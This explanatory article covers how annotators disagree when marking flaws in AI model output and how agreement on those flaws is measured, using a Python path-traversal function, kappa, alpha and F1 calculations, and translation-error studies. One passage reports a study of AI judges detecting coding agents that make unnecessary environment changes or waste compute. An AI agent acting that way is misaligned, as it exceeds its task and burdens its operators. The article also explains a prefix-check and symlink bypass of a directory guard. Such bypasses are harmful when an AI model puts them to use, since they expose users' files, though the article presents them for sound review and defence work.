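# Annotator disagreement over what counts as a flaw in model output

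## What annotators are asked to judge and where they can differ

Companies that build AI models pay annotators to review what the models write. Annotators read a piece of code, a summary or an argument and record what is wrong with it, either by marking a form or in their own words. Two annotators who review the same output often differ. One reports a flaw that the other doesn't mention, or both report it but only one thinks it matters.

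Developers use these records to train critics, which are models that point out flaws in another model's output. A critique is a statement of one or more flaws, usually attached to quotes from the output. Because the training data comes from annotators, it includes their disagreements.

### How human critiques train a critic

Developers want critics because of the way they train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This works only as far as people can tell good answers from bad ones. As ChatGPT improved, its mistakes became subtler and harder for human trainers to spot, according to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced a critic called CriticGPT. A critic gives the human reviewer a list of suspected faults to check.

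The simplest way to make a critic is to train a model to imitate human critiques. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had annotators read a passage, a question about one aspect of it and a model-written summary that answered the question, then describe a flaw in the summary. For a story about a king named Steve, the summary described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned a video game, since the story takes place in Minecraft. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on these examples. Given the passage, question and summary, the model learns to predict the human critique token by token, and its error is measured only on the human-written critique.

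A second method uses ratings. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT this way. They sampled several critiques of the same code and asked contractors to score each one from 1 to 7 on whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick, whether it contained a "fake problem", and how good it was compared with the others. They then fitted a reward model to predict these ratings and used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly. The critic can therefore make complaints that no annotator ever wrote, but it is rewarded for them only if they resemble what annotators rated well.

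Good human critiques are expensive, so some researchers try to do without them. *Critique-RL* (2025) starts with a reward based on whether a second model's answers are correct, so it needs tasks whose answers can be checked. Critic models trained on that reward alone gave more helpful feedback but did not get much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the method adds an earlier training stage that rewards this skill directly.

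Others still rely on people. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) concerns models that write a critique *c* of two answers and then give a verdict *l* on which is better. With *x* for the question and *y*<sub>A</sub> and *y*<sub>B</sub> for the answers, the probability of the whole output splits into two factors:

P(*c*, *l* | *x*, *y*<sub>A</sub>, *y*<sub>B</sub>) = P(*c* | *x*, *y*<sub>A</sub>, *y*<sub>B</sub>) · P(*l* | *x*, *y*<sub>A</sub>, *y*<sub>B</sub>, *c*)

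The method supervises both factors, the first by measuring how similar the model's critique is to a human one. That signal was about 86% accurate, and the researchers blame its errors for weaker results and unstable training. The annotator may also have overlooked a real flaw. A model that reports that flaw then matches the human critique less closely and may lose reward.

*EnGRICH* (2026) extracts general criteria from human critiques, then applies them to data where people recorded only a verdict. An annotator's idea of what counts as a flaw can therefore affect how outputs are judged even when no annotator critiqued them.

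### A function that guards a directory

One small piece of code can carry most of the problems that follow. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, asked programmers to write a Python function that takes a file path and returns a file object for the file at that path. The function must refuse access to files outside the directory "/safedir". McAleese and colleagues later put the same task to ChatGPT and ran CriticGPT on the answer. Condensed, the answer works like this:

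```python
def get_file_object(path):
    full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full_path.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise FileAccessError("Not allowed")
    try:
        return open(full_path, "r")
    except Exception as e:
        print(f"An error occurred: {e}")
```

The call to abspath() turns "/safedir/../etc/passwd", an attempt to get out of the directory, into "/etc/passwd", which the next line rejects. But startswith() only compares characters, so the function opens "/safedir_backup/keys.txt", which is outside the directory but also begins with "/safedir".

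A symbolic link, which is a file system entry that points somewhere else, can also lead from inside "/safedir" to a location outside it. Python's *os.path* documentation explains that abspath() only normalises a path, while realpath() resolves the links. It also warns that finding a common path prefix one character at a time is not secure, and recommends commonpath().

This is a substantive flaw, which is a real fault that makes the output fail its purpose or mislead its user. A file server that gives AI models access to a user's files had the same weakness until 2025. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025), a public security advisory, rates it 7.3, or "High". Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* reports finding a startsWith comparison in the server's source code.

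Even so, a competent reviewer could let it through. CodeQL, GitHub's code-scanning tool, has a help page on this kind of risk, *Uncontrolled data used in path expression*. Its example of good Python code normalises the path and then uses startswith() to check it against a directory name with no closing slash. CodeQL's *Partial path traversal vulnerability from remote*, a page for Java programmers, gives the same pattern a security severity of 9.3 because it can expose neighbouring directories. An annotator who consulted only the Python page would have missed the flaw despite taking the trouble to check.

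### Five judgements inside "finding a flaw"

An instruction to find the flaws in an output bundles together several questions:

- Presence: is anything wrong with the output?
- Location: where is the fault?
- Category: what kind of fault is it?
- Severity: how much does it matter?
- Validity: if someone else has made a complaint, is the complaint correct?

Saunders and colleagues collected most of these judgments in separate tasks. Annotators answered yes or no on whether a summary had any flaw in one task, wrote critiques in another, and judged whether a model's critique was valid and helpful in a third. In one experiment, annotators also gave each flaw a category and a severity from minor to critical.

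Agreement that an output has a flaw means little by itself, because annotators may have different flaws in mind. Three people may all say that the "/safedir" function has a flaw when one is thinking of the prefix check and another of the error message.

Someone has to decide whether annotators marking a flaw's location should mark single words, phrases or any stretch they like. Van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues (2021) say in *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it*, a guide to analysing errors in machine-written text, that the choice depends on the task. In the function, one annotator may highlight the startswith() line while another highlights abspath(), which fails to resolve links, even though both may have the same attack in mind.

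An error's category can be ambiguous even when everyone knows the facts. In an example from van Miltenburg and colleagues, a match report says player A scored two points, when A scored one and player B scored two. Annotators could mark either the number or the name as wrong, depending on which correction they imagine. Perry and colleagues met a similar difficulty with their "/safedir" task. The task requires a security restriction, so a flaw in that restriction is arguably also a failure to do the task. To resolve this, they defined correctness as opening files inside the directory and counted everything about keeping other files closed as security.

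Their two raters coded the participants' solutions on both scales. On the "/safedir" task, Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.70 for correctness and 0.875 for security. On another task, signing a message, kappa was higher for correctness (0.869) than for security (0.679). Within each task, the same raters judged the same code on both questions. Part of the gap may come from how the answers were spread over the categories, which also affects kappa.

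A severity scale can fail to cover the case being rated. Perry and colleagues called a "/safedir" solution partially secure if it blocked either ".." or symbolic links but not both, and insecure if it blocked neither. ChatGPT's function ignores links and blocks the ordinary ".." attack, but it lets through "/safedir/../safedir_backup/keys.txt", which also contains "..". "Partially secure" seems right because the function blocks the ordinary attack, but a strict rater could defend "insecure" because it doesn't block every attack that uses "..".

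Annotators who judge someone else's complaint don't have to search for flaws themselves, and they can agree completely if the question is narrow enough. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two doctoral students in security independently judged whether 50 findings from automated audits matched a known vulnerability, and they agreed on all 50. But they had a documented vulnerability to compare against, and most complaints come without one.

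*CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of AI code reviewers, also starts from a known bug, but it has an automated judge sort comments into three groups: those that hit the bug, those that are correct and actionable but about a different issue, and noise. The known bug doesn't help the judge tell the last two apart, so that decision is as hard as judging without a reference. In a study by Saunders and colleagues, people who had written deliberately misleading summaries checked other annotators' unaided critiques of those summaries and accepted only 73% as valid.

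Careful annotators can disagree about CriticGPT's comment on startswith(). The comment correctly identifies two risks, links and similarly named directories, but its suggested fix, applying commonpath() to the output of abspath(), prevents only the second. Whether an annotator calls the critique "valid" depends on whether they are grading the diagnosis or the fix.

### Three lists and three sources of difference

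Suppose three annotators review the function and list its flaws, rating the severity of each. The annotators and their lists are invented, but the three complaints are adapted from the ones CriticGPT made.

| Complaint | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The startswith() check lets in files outside "/safedir" | critical | critical | not listed |
| The error message prints details of the failure | minor | not listed | major |
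| The function opens files in read-only mode | not listed | major | not listed |

The table has four blanks, and they do not all mean the same thing.

C tested a path with "..", saw the function reject it and went on to the next line. If shown the path "/safedir_backup/keys.txt", C would accept the complaint at once. C's mistake is an omission, a failure to mark a flaw that the annotator would accept if shown it. Omissions are common. Saunders and colleagues had annotators plant a hard-to-detect flaw in a summary. Other annotators working without help found it 27% of the time, although they were told to write as many different critiques as they could. With a model's suggestions, they found it 45% of the time.

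All three annotators know what the code does, but they disagree about the read-only mode because they read the task differently. The task asks for "a File object" and never mentions writing. B assumes that the caller may want to change the file, and so considers a function that can only read incomplete. A and C assume that the task only requires reading. Van Miltenburg and colleagues call some errors "contextually wrong", such as formal language, which is a mistake only if the goal was an informal text. AI reviewers have the same problem. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) sorts the reasons that models give for rejecting correct code, and its "added requirement" category covers complaints that hold the code to a condition nobody had stated. B's complaint belongs in that category if A and C have read the task correctly, but the task's wording does not settle whether they have.

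The last disagreement is over the error message. B noticed the print statement and agreed that it could reveal something about the system, but left it off the list as a nitpick, a complaint that is true but too small to matter for the output's purpose. A listed it as minor and C as major. The annotators have different thresholds for what matters, both in how serious they consider a flaw and in how serious a flaw must be to list. Two annotators can therefore both call a flaw minor and still disagree about whether to list it. McAleese and colleagues wrote that CriticGPT had overstated the severity of its comments on the error message and the read-only mode.

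*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) adopts a coarser distinction from general work on annotation, between annotation errors and human label variation. Annotation errors are labels given for invalid reasons, such as a slip or a misunderstood instruction. Human label variation occurs when people give different labels that are all valid. C's omission is an error, and B's threshold is variation. Differences in how annotators read the task can be either. B made a mistake if the instructions specified that the function only needed to read files, but not if they left this open.

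Knowing which items annotators disagree on cannot separate these causes either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human coders classifying texts. In the more reliable studies, the models' average agreement with a third human was about 0.89 when two other human coders agreed and 0.66 when they disagreed. The paper infers that much of the disagreement reflects ambiguity in the texts or the coding instructions. That inference is plausible for text classification but applies less well to flaw-finding, because an unambiguous but well-hidden bug would also divide both people and models.

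A critic trained on these lists learns what to report and what to leave out, but the lists don't show whether an annotator omitted a flaw by mistake or on purpose. From C's list alone, it would learn to report a print statement but not the security hole that exposes other people's files. McAleese and colleagues saw a related effect in one version of CriticGPT, which learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the bugs it had trained on.

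## How to measure agreement on flaws

To measure how much annotators disagree, a developer has two or more people review the same outputs separately, then compares the flaws they record. The developer chooses a unit of comparison, decides which complaints refer to the same flaw, and calculates a statistic. The choice of unit and the matching of complaints can change the result as much as the choice of formula.

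### Choosing the unit

The unit is what annotators agree or disagree about. If the unit is the whole output, each annotator's review counts as a single label, such as "flaw" or "no flaw". By this measure, the three annotators who reviewed the "/safedir" function agree perfectly because each listed at least one complaint, even though no complaint appears on all three lists.

A score for the whole output can hide just as much disagreement. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), experts mark each translation error with a category and a severity. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) uses the standard MQM formula, which counts 5 points for a major error and 1 for most minor ones. An annotator who reports one major error would give the same score as one who reports five unrelated minor errors.

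Agreement can also be measured on a smaller unit, the passage. The developer splits the output into words, lines or sentences and checks which ones each annotator marked. This shows whether the annotators found flaws in the same places. But a complaint that covers a whole paragraph counts for more than one that covers a word, and a missing feature has no passage to mark.

The remaining option is to measure agreement on single complaints. This is usually the most informative unit for training a critic, since the critic has to produce complaints, but it is also the most awkward because the complaints don't exist until annotators write them.

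### Matching the complaints

Measuring agreement between two annotators, A and B, first requires deciding which of their complaints are the same. The easiest method to automate is comparing the passages they marked. Suppose A highlights `full_path.startswith("/safedir")`, which is 32 characters long, and B highlights only `startswith`, which is 10. These don't match if the passages must be identical, but they match perfectly if any overlap is enough. A score based on the 10 characters they share falls in between, at 2 × 10 / (32 + 10) = 0.48. Almaghout and colleagues report both an any-overlap score and a character score, as well as stricter versions that also require the category or severity to match.

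Rules that match flaws by position can miss real agreement and count false agreement. If one annotator highlights startswith() and another highlights abspath(), the rules record a disagreement even when both mean the same attack. They also count a match when two people highlight the print statement for different reasons, one because it reveals details of the failure and the other because the function then continues and returns nothing instead of a file.

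The alternative is to match by meaning, where a person or a model judges whether two complaints describe the same fault. A sensible test is whether one correction would resolve both. This judgement can be unreliable, so it helps to have two people match a sample independently.

The developer also needs a rule for matching complaints that differ in scope. A might write separate complaints about similarly named directories and symbolic links, while B writes one complaint that covers both. If each complaint can match only one other, A has a complaint left over, even though both annotators noticed the same problems. If one complaint can match several, a vague remark such as "the path check is unsafe" could match almost anything. It is simpler to tell annotators in advance how finely to divide their complaints.

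### Agreement on whether an output has a flaw

For one label per output, the matching is trivial and the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa. Suppose A and B each review 100 outputs:

| | B: flaw | B: no flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: flaw | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| A: no flaw | 10 | 55 | 65 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 75 outputs, so the observed agreement *P*<sub>o</sub> is 0.75. Some of this would happen even if they labelled at random. A says "flaw" 35% of the time and B 30%, so by chance they would both say "flaw" on 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.105 of the outputs and both say "no flaw" on 0.65 × 0.70 = 0.455. The chance agreement *P*<sub>e</sub> is the sum, 0.56. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that the annotators fill:

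κ = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>) = (0.75 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.43

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> / *D*<sub>e</sub>

*D*<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement, and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. *D*<sub>e</sub> is the probability that two labels drawn at random from everyone's pooled labels would differ. The pool here has 65 "flaw" labels and 135 "no flaw" labels, so *D*<sub>e</sub> = 2 × 65 × 135 / (200 × 199) = 0.44. *D*<sub>o</sub> is 0.25, so alpha is 0.43.

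Alpha works for any number of annotators. It also works for numbers and ordered scales, if the developer replaces "same or different" with a distance, such as the squared difference between two scores. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics, states that alpha is equivalent to kappa when two annotators give unordered labels and leave nothing blank. This is nearly true when they flag at similar rates, as in the table, but the statistics can differ when the rates do. If A flags 40 of 100 outputs and B flags only 10 of those 40 and nothing else, kappa is 0.29 and alpha is 0.20. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each annotator's own flagging rate, whereas alpha treats annotators as interchangeable. Alpha seems the better choice for a dataset that mixes many people's work, because a critic trained on it usually isn't told who gave each label.

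Alpha can also handle missing data. If a spreadsheet has a blank wherever an annotator did not list a complaint, software may treat the blank as missing and skip it. The calculation then covers only complaints that at least two people made and does not count omissions as disagreement. A blank should count as missing only when the annotator never reviewed the output.

### When flaws are rare

Now suppose the outputs are better. Both annotators flag 2 outputs, A alone flags 4, B alone flags 4, and the other 90 get no flags. The annotators agree on 92 outputs instead of 75, yet kappa drops to 0.29.

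The drop comes from the chance term. Each annotator marks 94 of the 100 outputs "no flaw", so *P*<sub>e</sub> = 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.89. The number of disagreements expected by chance falls from 44 to about 11, so eight disagreements is only about three fewer than chance would produce.

James calls this the "κ paradox" and describes Gwet's AC1 as more stable when one label is rare. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. For two labels, that term is 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of both annotators' labels that are "flaw". In the second example, chance agreement is only 0.11 by this formula.

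| | Flaws common | Flaws rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag / A alone / B alone / neither | 20 / 15 / 10 / 55 | 2 / 4 / 4 / 90 |
| Observed agreement | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Positive agreement | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Negative agreement | 0.81 | 0.96 |

The last two rows suggest that the paradox is partly a real finding. Positive agreement is twice the number of outputs that both annotators flagged, divided by the total number of flags, or 2 × 2 / (6 + 6) = 0.33 in the second example. When one of these annotators flags a rare flaw, there is only a one in three chance that the other flagged the same output. Negative agreement is the same calculation for "no flaw". AC1 rises to 0.91 because the annotators agree about the outputs with no flaw, and that agreement is of limited use to someone collecting flaws.

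In real data, raw agreement can be very high while kappa is close to zero. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges could spot misbehaviour by coding agents. Three people labelled 200 agent runs, and the researchers compared each judge's verdicts with the majority label, using the same arithmetic as for two annotators. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the human label 98% of the time, with a kappa of −0.01, both on whether the agent had made unnecessary changes to its computing environment and on whether it had wasted computing resources. Gemini 3 Flash agreed 92.5% of the time on the first question and 93.5% on the second, with kappas of −0.01 and −0.02.

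Do and colleagues attribute the low kappas largely to the rarity of both kinds of misbehaviour. This is correct, but if the percentages and the kappas come from the same 200 runs, the negative kappa also means that the judge and the human majority never flagged the same run. With 98% agreement, they disagreed on four runs, so a single shared flag would have made kappa positive. The 98% agreement is therefore almost no evidence of whether the judge can detect the misbehaviour.

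Kappa can be well above zero even when flaws are rare. In *CliniCIRCA*, Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026) had a language model check timelines of events from psychiatric patients' hospital records, and compared its verdicts with labels that clinicians had verified. Only 3.96% of the events were errors, but kappa was 0.655, with positive agreement of 0.669, negative agreement of 0.986 and AC1 of 0.972. Kappa and positive agreement are almost equal, as happens when nearly all the items are unflagged.

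The same annotators can get very different kappas on different models. In *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena, 2018), two people marked errors in 100 sentences translated from English into Croatian by three systems. For words left untranslated, kappa was 0.86 on each of the two older systems and −0.02 on the neural one, which rarely made this mistake. A developer who tracks kappa from one model version to the next could therefore see it fall only because the new version makes an error less often. Readers can see this cause if the report gives the four counts (how often both annotators, only the first, only the second, or neither marked the error), or at least positive and negative agreement.

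### Agreement on lists of flaws

When annotators write free lists, the natural statistic is the F1 score. Suppose A names 6 flaws in an output, B names 4, and 3 of them match. Taking A's list as the reference, B's precision is 3/4, the share of B's complaints that A also made. B's recall is 3/6, the share of A's complaints that B found. F1 combines the two, and simplifies to twice the number of matches divided by the total number of complaints:

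F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 3 / (6 + 4) = 0.6

F1 is the same if B's list is the reference, so nobody has to decide which annotator is right. If matched complaints must also have the same severity, and only 2 of the 3 do, F1 falls to 2 × 2 / 10 = 0.4. The same calculation on marked passages gives span F1.

This is the formula for positive agreement again, with complaints in place of outputs. Negative agreement has no counterpart for free lists, so kappa does not suit them. Calculating kappa requires the number of possible complaints that both annotators considered and rejected, which nobody recorded. For example, neither annotator complained that the "/safedir" function is written in Python, or that its name has too many underscores. It is unclear whether these count as two agreed absences or none, or whether there are thousands more.

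The answer matters, because kappa changes with whatever number the developer picks. With 3 matches, 3 complaints from A alone and 1 from B alone:

| Assumed number of agreed absences | Kappa |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.27 |
| 10 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.58 |
| No limit | approaches 0.60 |

Kappa approaches F1 as the number of possible complaints grows. If that number is very large, F1 is close to what kappa would have been, and we can calculate it without inventing the number. Switching to alpha does not help. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, describes alpha as a measure for people who judge the same predefined units, and a free list of complaints has no such units.

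A developer can avoid this problem with a checklist. If every annotator must answer yes or no to the same 20 questions, an unticked box means "no" and kappa applies. But the result still depends on the questions chosen. Questions about flaws that almost never occur add easy agreements and can raise kappa, just as extra absences do in the table.

F1 does not correct for chance agreement. This is harmless when two annotators each mark a few flaws in a long document, but not when each highlights half of a short paragraph. James describes a statistic called gamma that does correct for chance. It finds the best alignment between two sets of marked passages and accounts for differences in both position and category, but it is complicated and slow to compute.

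F1 is also undefined when both lists are empty. One can score such an output as 1, since the annotators agree, or leave it out, and the choice matters a lot if most outputs are clean. The overall score also depends on whether one averages F1 across outputs or pools all the complaints first. The output above has an F1 of 0.6. If A names one flaw in a second output and B names none, that output has an F1 of 0. The average is 0.3, but pooling gives 2 × 3 / (7 + 4) = 0.55 because it gives more weight to outputs with long lists.

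With more than two annotators, the usual approach is to average over pairs. In the three lists of flaws in the "/safedir" function, A and B each have two complaints and share one, so their F1 is 0.5. F1 is 0.67 for A and C and 0 for B and C, which makes the average 0.39. If severity must match too, A and C no longer agree about the error message, and the average drops to 0.17. In the same reviews, the annotators agreed perfectly on the whole-output label.

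### How the unit changes the verdict

Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, measured this effect on one set of annotations. Three of the researchers involved in the project marked errors in texts that four AI systems had written from data such as weather readings and phone specifications. There were 240 texts, 60 from each system. The researchers then calculated alpha at three levels:

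| Unit | What the annotators had to agree on | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Token (a word or part of one) | whether it belongs to an error, and of what type | 0.369 |
| Output | the number of errors | 0.578 |
| System | the average number of errors per output | 0.902 |

Agreement between these annotators looks very low by the first figure and almost complete by the last. Part of the low token score comes from annotators marking different boundaries for the same error. In Song and colleagues' example, one annotator marks "5000 mAh" and another marks "Li-Ion 5000 mAh". Counting errors per output removes that problem, but it also treats two annotators as agreeing when each finds two errors, even if the errors are different. Averaging the counts by system then lets the extra errors an annotator marks in one text offset the errors they leave unmarked in another.

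The three figures aren't perfectly comparable. The token figure uses a same-or-different distance and the other two use squared differences between counts, so the formula changes along with the unit. Four systems are also very few units for calculating an alpha, and they were easy to tell apart because they differed widely in quality.

Translation research shows a similar pattern. Klubička and colleagues checked whether their two annotators had recorded the same kinds of error in the same sentence, without requiring them to mark the same words. Kappa was 0.64 for whether a sentence contained any error and 0.51 for specific categories. Earlier work with MQM had found 0.25 to 0.34 when comparing individual tokens. In one Croatian sentence, both annotators reported a word-order error but highlighted different words, perhaps because they imagined different corrections. Some of the improvement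 may have come from the annotators occasionally discussing difficult sentences, which tends to raise agreement.

High agreement about systems is enough to decide which is best, but it is poor evidence that the individual critiques are good training examples, because a critic learns from one output at a time.

### Severity and comparisons between outputs

Severity levels have an order, so confusing minor with critical is worse than confusing minor with major. Weighted kappa takes this into account. Each disagreement has a weight *w*, and

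κ<sub>w</sub> = 1 − (average weight observed) / (average weight expected by chance)

Linear weights count the number of steps between two ratings, so minor against critical weighs 2. Quadratic weights square the number of steps, so it weighs 4. Suppose A and B rate 50 matched complaints as follows:

| | B: minor | B: major | B: critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: minor | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| A: major | 5 | 10 | 5 |
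| A: critical | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Ordinary kappa is 0.38. All 20 disagreements are one step apart, so the average observed weight is 0.4 with either linear or quadratic weights. The average expected by chance is 0.8 with linear weights, giving a weighted kappa of 0.50, and 1.12 with quadratic weights, giving 0.64. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret if the report doesn't name the weights.

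Correlation can miss differences in threshold. James points out that two annotators can correlate perfectly while one always scores higher than the other. For example, B could rate every flaw major that A rates minor. Even weighted kappa is limited, because severity ratings can be compared only for flaws that both annotators reported. Those may be the more obvious flaws, on which agreement is likely to be higher.

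Developers who train models on preferences ask annotators which of two outputs is better. Kappa works here too, with "first" and "second" as the labels. If the developer shuffles the order of the outputs in each pair, each label comes up about half the time and chance agreement is close to 0.5. Annotators who agree on 75 pairs out of 100 have a kappa of (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.5. If ties are allowed, the answers form an ordered scale from "first" through "tie" to "second", so weighted kappa applies.

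Shuffling avoids the rare-label problem, but the score still depends on which pairs the developer picks, because annotators can easily tell a good output from a terrible one. According to Almaghout and colleagues, earlier research found that annotators who marked errors in two translations side by side agreed more about which was better than annotators who marked each translation separately. In either design, people can prefer the same output because of different flaws.

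### Baselines, uncertainty and cut-offs

A low agreement score is easier to interpret if the developer also measures how consistently each annotator judges the same output. To do this, the developer slips some outputs back into the queue once the annotator has probably forgotten them, then calculates the same statistic on the annotator's first and second judgments.

Suppose that half the outputs have a flaw and that an annotator gives the intended label 90% of the time and slips at random otherwise. If the annotator labels every output twice, the two passes agree when the annotator slips on both or on neither. This happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.64. Two annotators with identical standards and the same rate of slips would also reach 0.64. If their actual kappa is 0.43, random slips don't explain all of their disagreement, and the annotators must also differ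 in some consistent way. They could differ in standards or in knowledge, since an annotator who doesn't know about symbolic links will miss a flaw involving them on both passes. Distinguishing these two causes takes a further step, such as showing annotators the complaints they didn't make.

Scores from small samples are also imprecise. James recommends reporting confidence intervals. A rough standard error for kappa is √(*P*<sub>o</sub>(1 − *P*<sub>o</sub>) / *n*) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>), where *n* is the number of outputs. In the first example of 100 outputs, this gives a 95% interval from about 0.24 to 0.62. In the example with rare flaws, the interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.76, so agreement could be anywhere from no better than chance to quite good. The formula is crude when so few outputs have flags, but a hundred outputs are still far too few to measure agreement on rare flaws.

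A common convention in the social sciences is to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8, draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8, and discard anything lower. Almaghout and colleagues apply the 0.667 threshold to translation errors. The convention is a useful warning against drawing firm conclusions from one annotator's marks, but James notes that some researchers consider such thresholds too rigid for complex or subjective tasks. The level of agreement required should depend on how serious the consequences of a mistake would be.

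The cut-offs also don't carry over to F1, which has no standard scale. The same annotations might have an F1 of 0.7 if any overlap counts as a match, but 0.4 if the passages must be identical. Cut-offs for a single annotator also don't carry over to the average of several. By the Spearman–Brown formula, *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), a reliability *r* of 0.43 for a single annotator corresponds to about 0.79 for the average of *k* = 5. This assumes that the annotators make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful for a well-hidden bug.

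Labels can pass an agreement cut-off and still be wrong. James distinguishes reliability (consistency between annotators) from validity (whether they are measuring the right thing) and warns that oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement. For instance, annotators who all trusted CodeQL's Python help page could agree perfectly, but wrongly, that the startswith() check is safe.

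## How much annotators agree on presence, category and severity

The most detailed recent figures come from translation. In October 2026, Almaghout and colleagues at Apple compared three independent rounds of MQM annotation on the same machine translations. These were English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations from WMT23, a 2023 research competition. Annotators could rate each error as major or minor. Eight to ten people worked on each language pair, so each round combines several people's work.

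The team also had professional annotators mark a second set of translations, covering 70 language pairs, in two rounds. These are the F1 scores between rounds, averaged over language pairs:

| What two rounds had to agree on | WMT23 | 70 language pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Any overlap between marked passages | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Overlap, and both call the error major | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Overlap, and both call it minor | 0.33 | 0.27 |
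| Overlap, and both call it a mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Overlap, and both call it awkward wording | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| The text has no error | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The first row means that roughly half of the marks in one WMT23 round overlapped with a mark in another. The next four rows combine disagreement about what to mark with disagreement about how to describe it.

### Presence

In the WMT23 column, agreement is lowest for texts with no error. A text left unmarked in one round was also left unmarked in another only about one time in ten. Almaghout and colleagues attribute this to long texts and disputes over minor errors. The English sources averaged 144 words and the Chinese ones 264 characters. In a nearly perfect translation of that length, annotators often disagree about whether a subtle imperfection counts as an error, and a single mark means the whole text no longer counts as error-free.

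This effect can be strong. Suppose a translation has ten doubtful spots, and each annotator independently marks each spot with a probability of 0.2. An annotator leaves the whole text unmarked with a probability of 0.8<sup>10</sup> = 0.11. Two annotators both do so with a probability of 0.11² = 0.012, so the F1 for "no error" is 2 × 0.012 / (0.11 + 0.11) = 0.11. If the text had only one doubtful spot, F1 would be 0.8, although the annotators would be just as likely to disagree about that spot as about each of the ten.

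A clean label on a long output is therefore weak evidence that a second annotator would find no flaws. This makes it harder to train a critic, which learns when to report nothing from outputs labeled clean. Asking annotators to mark only major errors would leave fewer doubtful cases, but they would then have to agree on which errors are major.

Agreement on clean texts was much higher, with an F1 of 0.47, in a third dataset that Almaghout and colleagues examined. Its annotators gave each error a severity but no category, then scored the translation themselves. Most of these texts were long too, so length can't be the only influence on agreement. The simpler scheme may have helped, but the languages and translations were also different. F1 also rises by chance when annotators leave more texts unmarked.

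Older work on short texts found better agreement about presence. Qian, Orăsan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Chinese-English Machine Translation of Emotion-Loaded Microblog Texts*, asked two qualified translators to mark translation errors that changed the emotion of a social media post. On the about 550 posts both annotated, kappa for whether there was an error was 0.67. The question was narrow, and about half of the translations in the full dataset had an error, so rare labels did not lower kappa.

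Some annotators also mark flaws that don't exist. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, paid 124 crowd workers to check short promotional summaries of hotels against the hotels' descriptions. Two workers checked each summary. Span F1 for any overlap was 0.28 for shorter descriptions and 0.34 for longer ones. Experts reviewed 60 of the marks and found that 32 were not errors. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the description marked it as unsupported.

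Only 24% of the workers passed both attention checks, one of which was a summary that said a hotel in Dubai had views across the Hudson River. The low F1 in this study therefore reflects careless work as well as real differences of judgement.

Annotators can also agree very closely that an output is bad because the flaw is obvious and the scoring rule is clear. Almaghout and colleagues found alphas above 0.90 for quality scores on translations from English into Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of these translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead, and the instructions told annotators to give a score of zero for the wrong variety. Agreement on such an obvious flaw is weak evidence of how the annotators would handle subtler ones.

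### Category

In the WMT23 data, agreement between annotators was about twice as high for mistranslations (0.37) as for awkward wording (0.19). An annotator can check a suspected mistranslation against the source text, but the same check can't determine whether wording is "awkward", because that category covers wording that is accurate and grammatical but has the wrong style.

Almaghout and colleagues observe that annotators agree more on common categories than on rare ones. This is broadly true, but agreement also seems to depend on how easily an annotator can check the error. In the set of 70 language pairs, F1 was between 0.22 and 0.25 for wrong date, time and currency formats, which were all rare, but only 0.13 for awkward wording, one of the most common categories.

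Song and colleagues found the same contrast in texts that AI systems wrote from data. Alpha for individual tokens was 0.37 overall but 0.02 for the category "misleading". Alpha for the number of errors per text was 0.55 for incorrect facts, 0.53 for statements that the data could neither confirm nor refute, and 0.03 for misleading statements. Even when the researchers averaged the counts by system, alpha for "misleading" was slightly negative.

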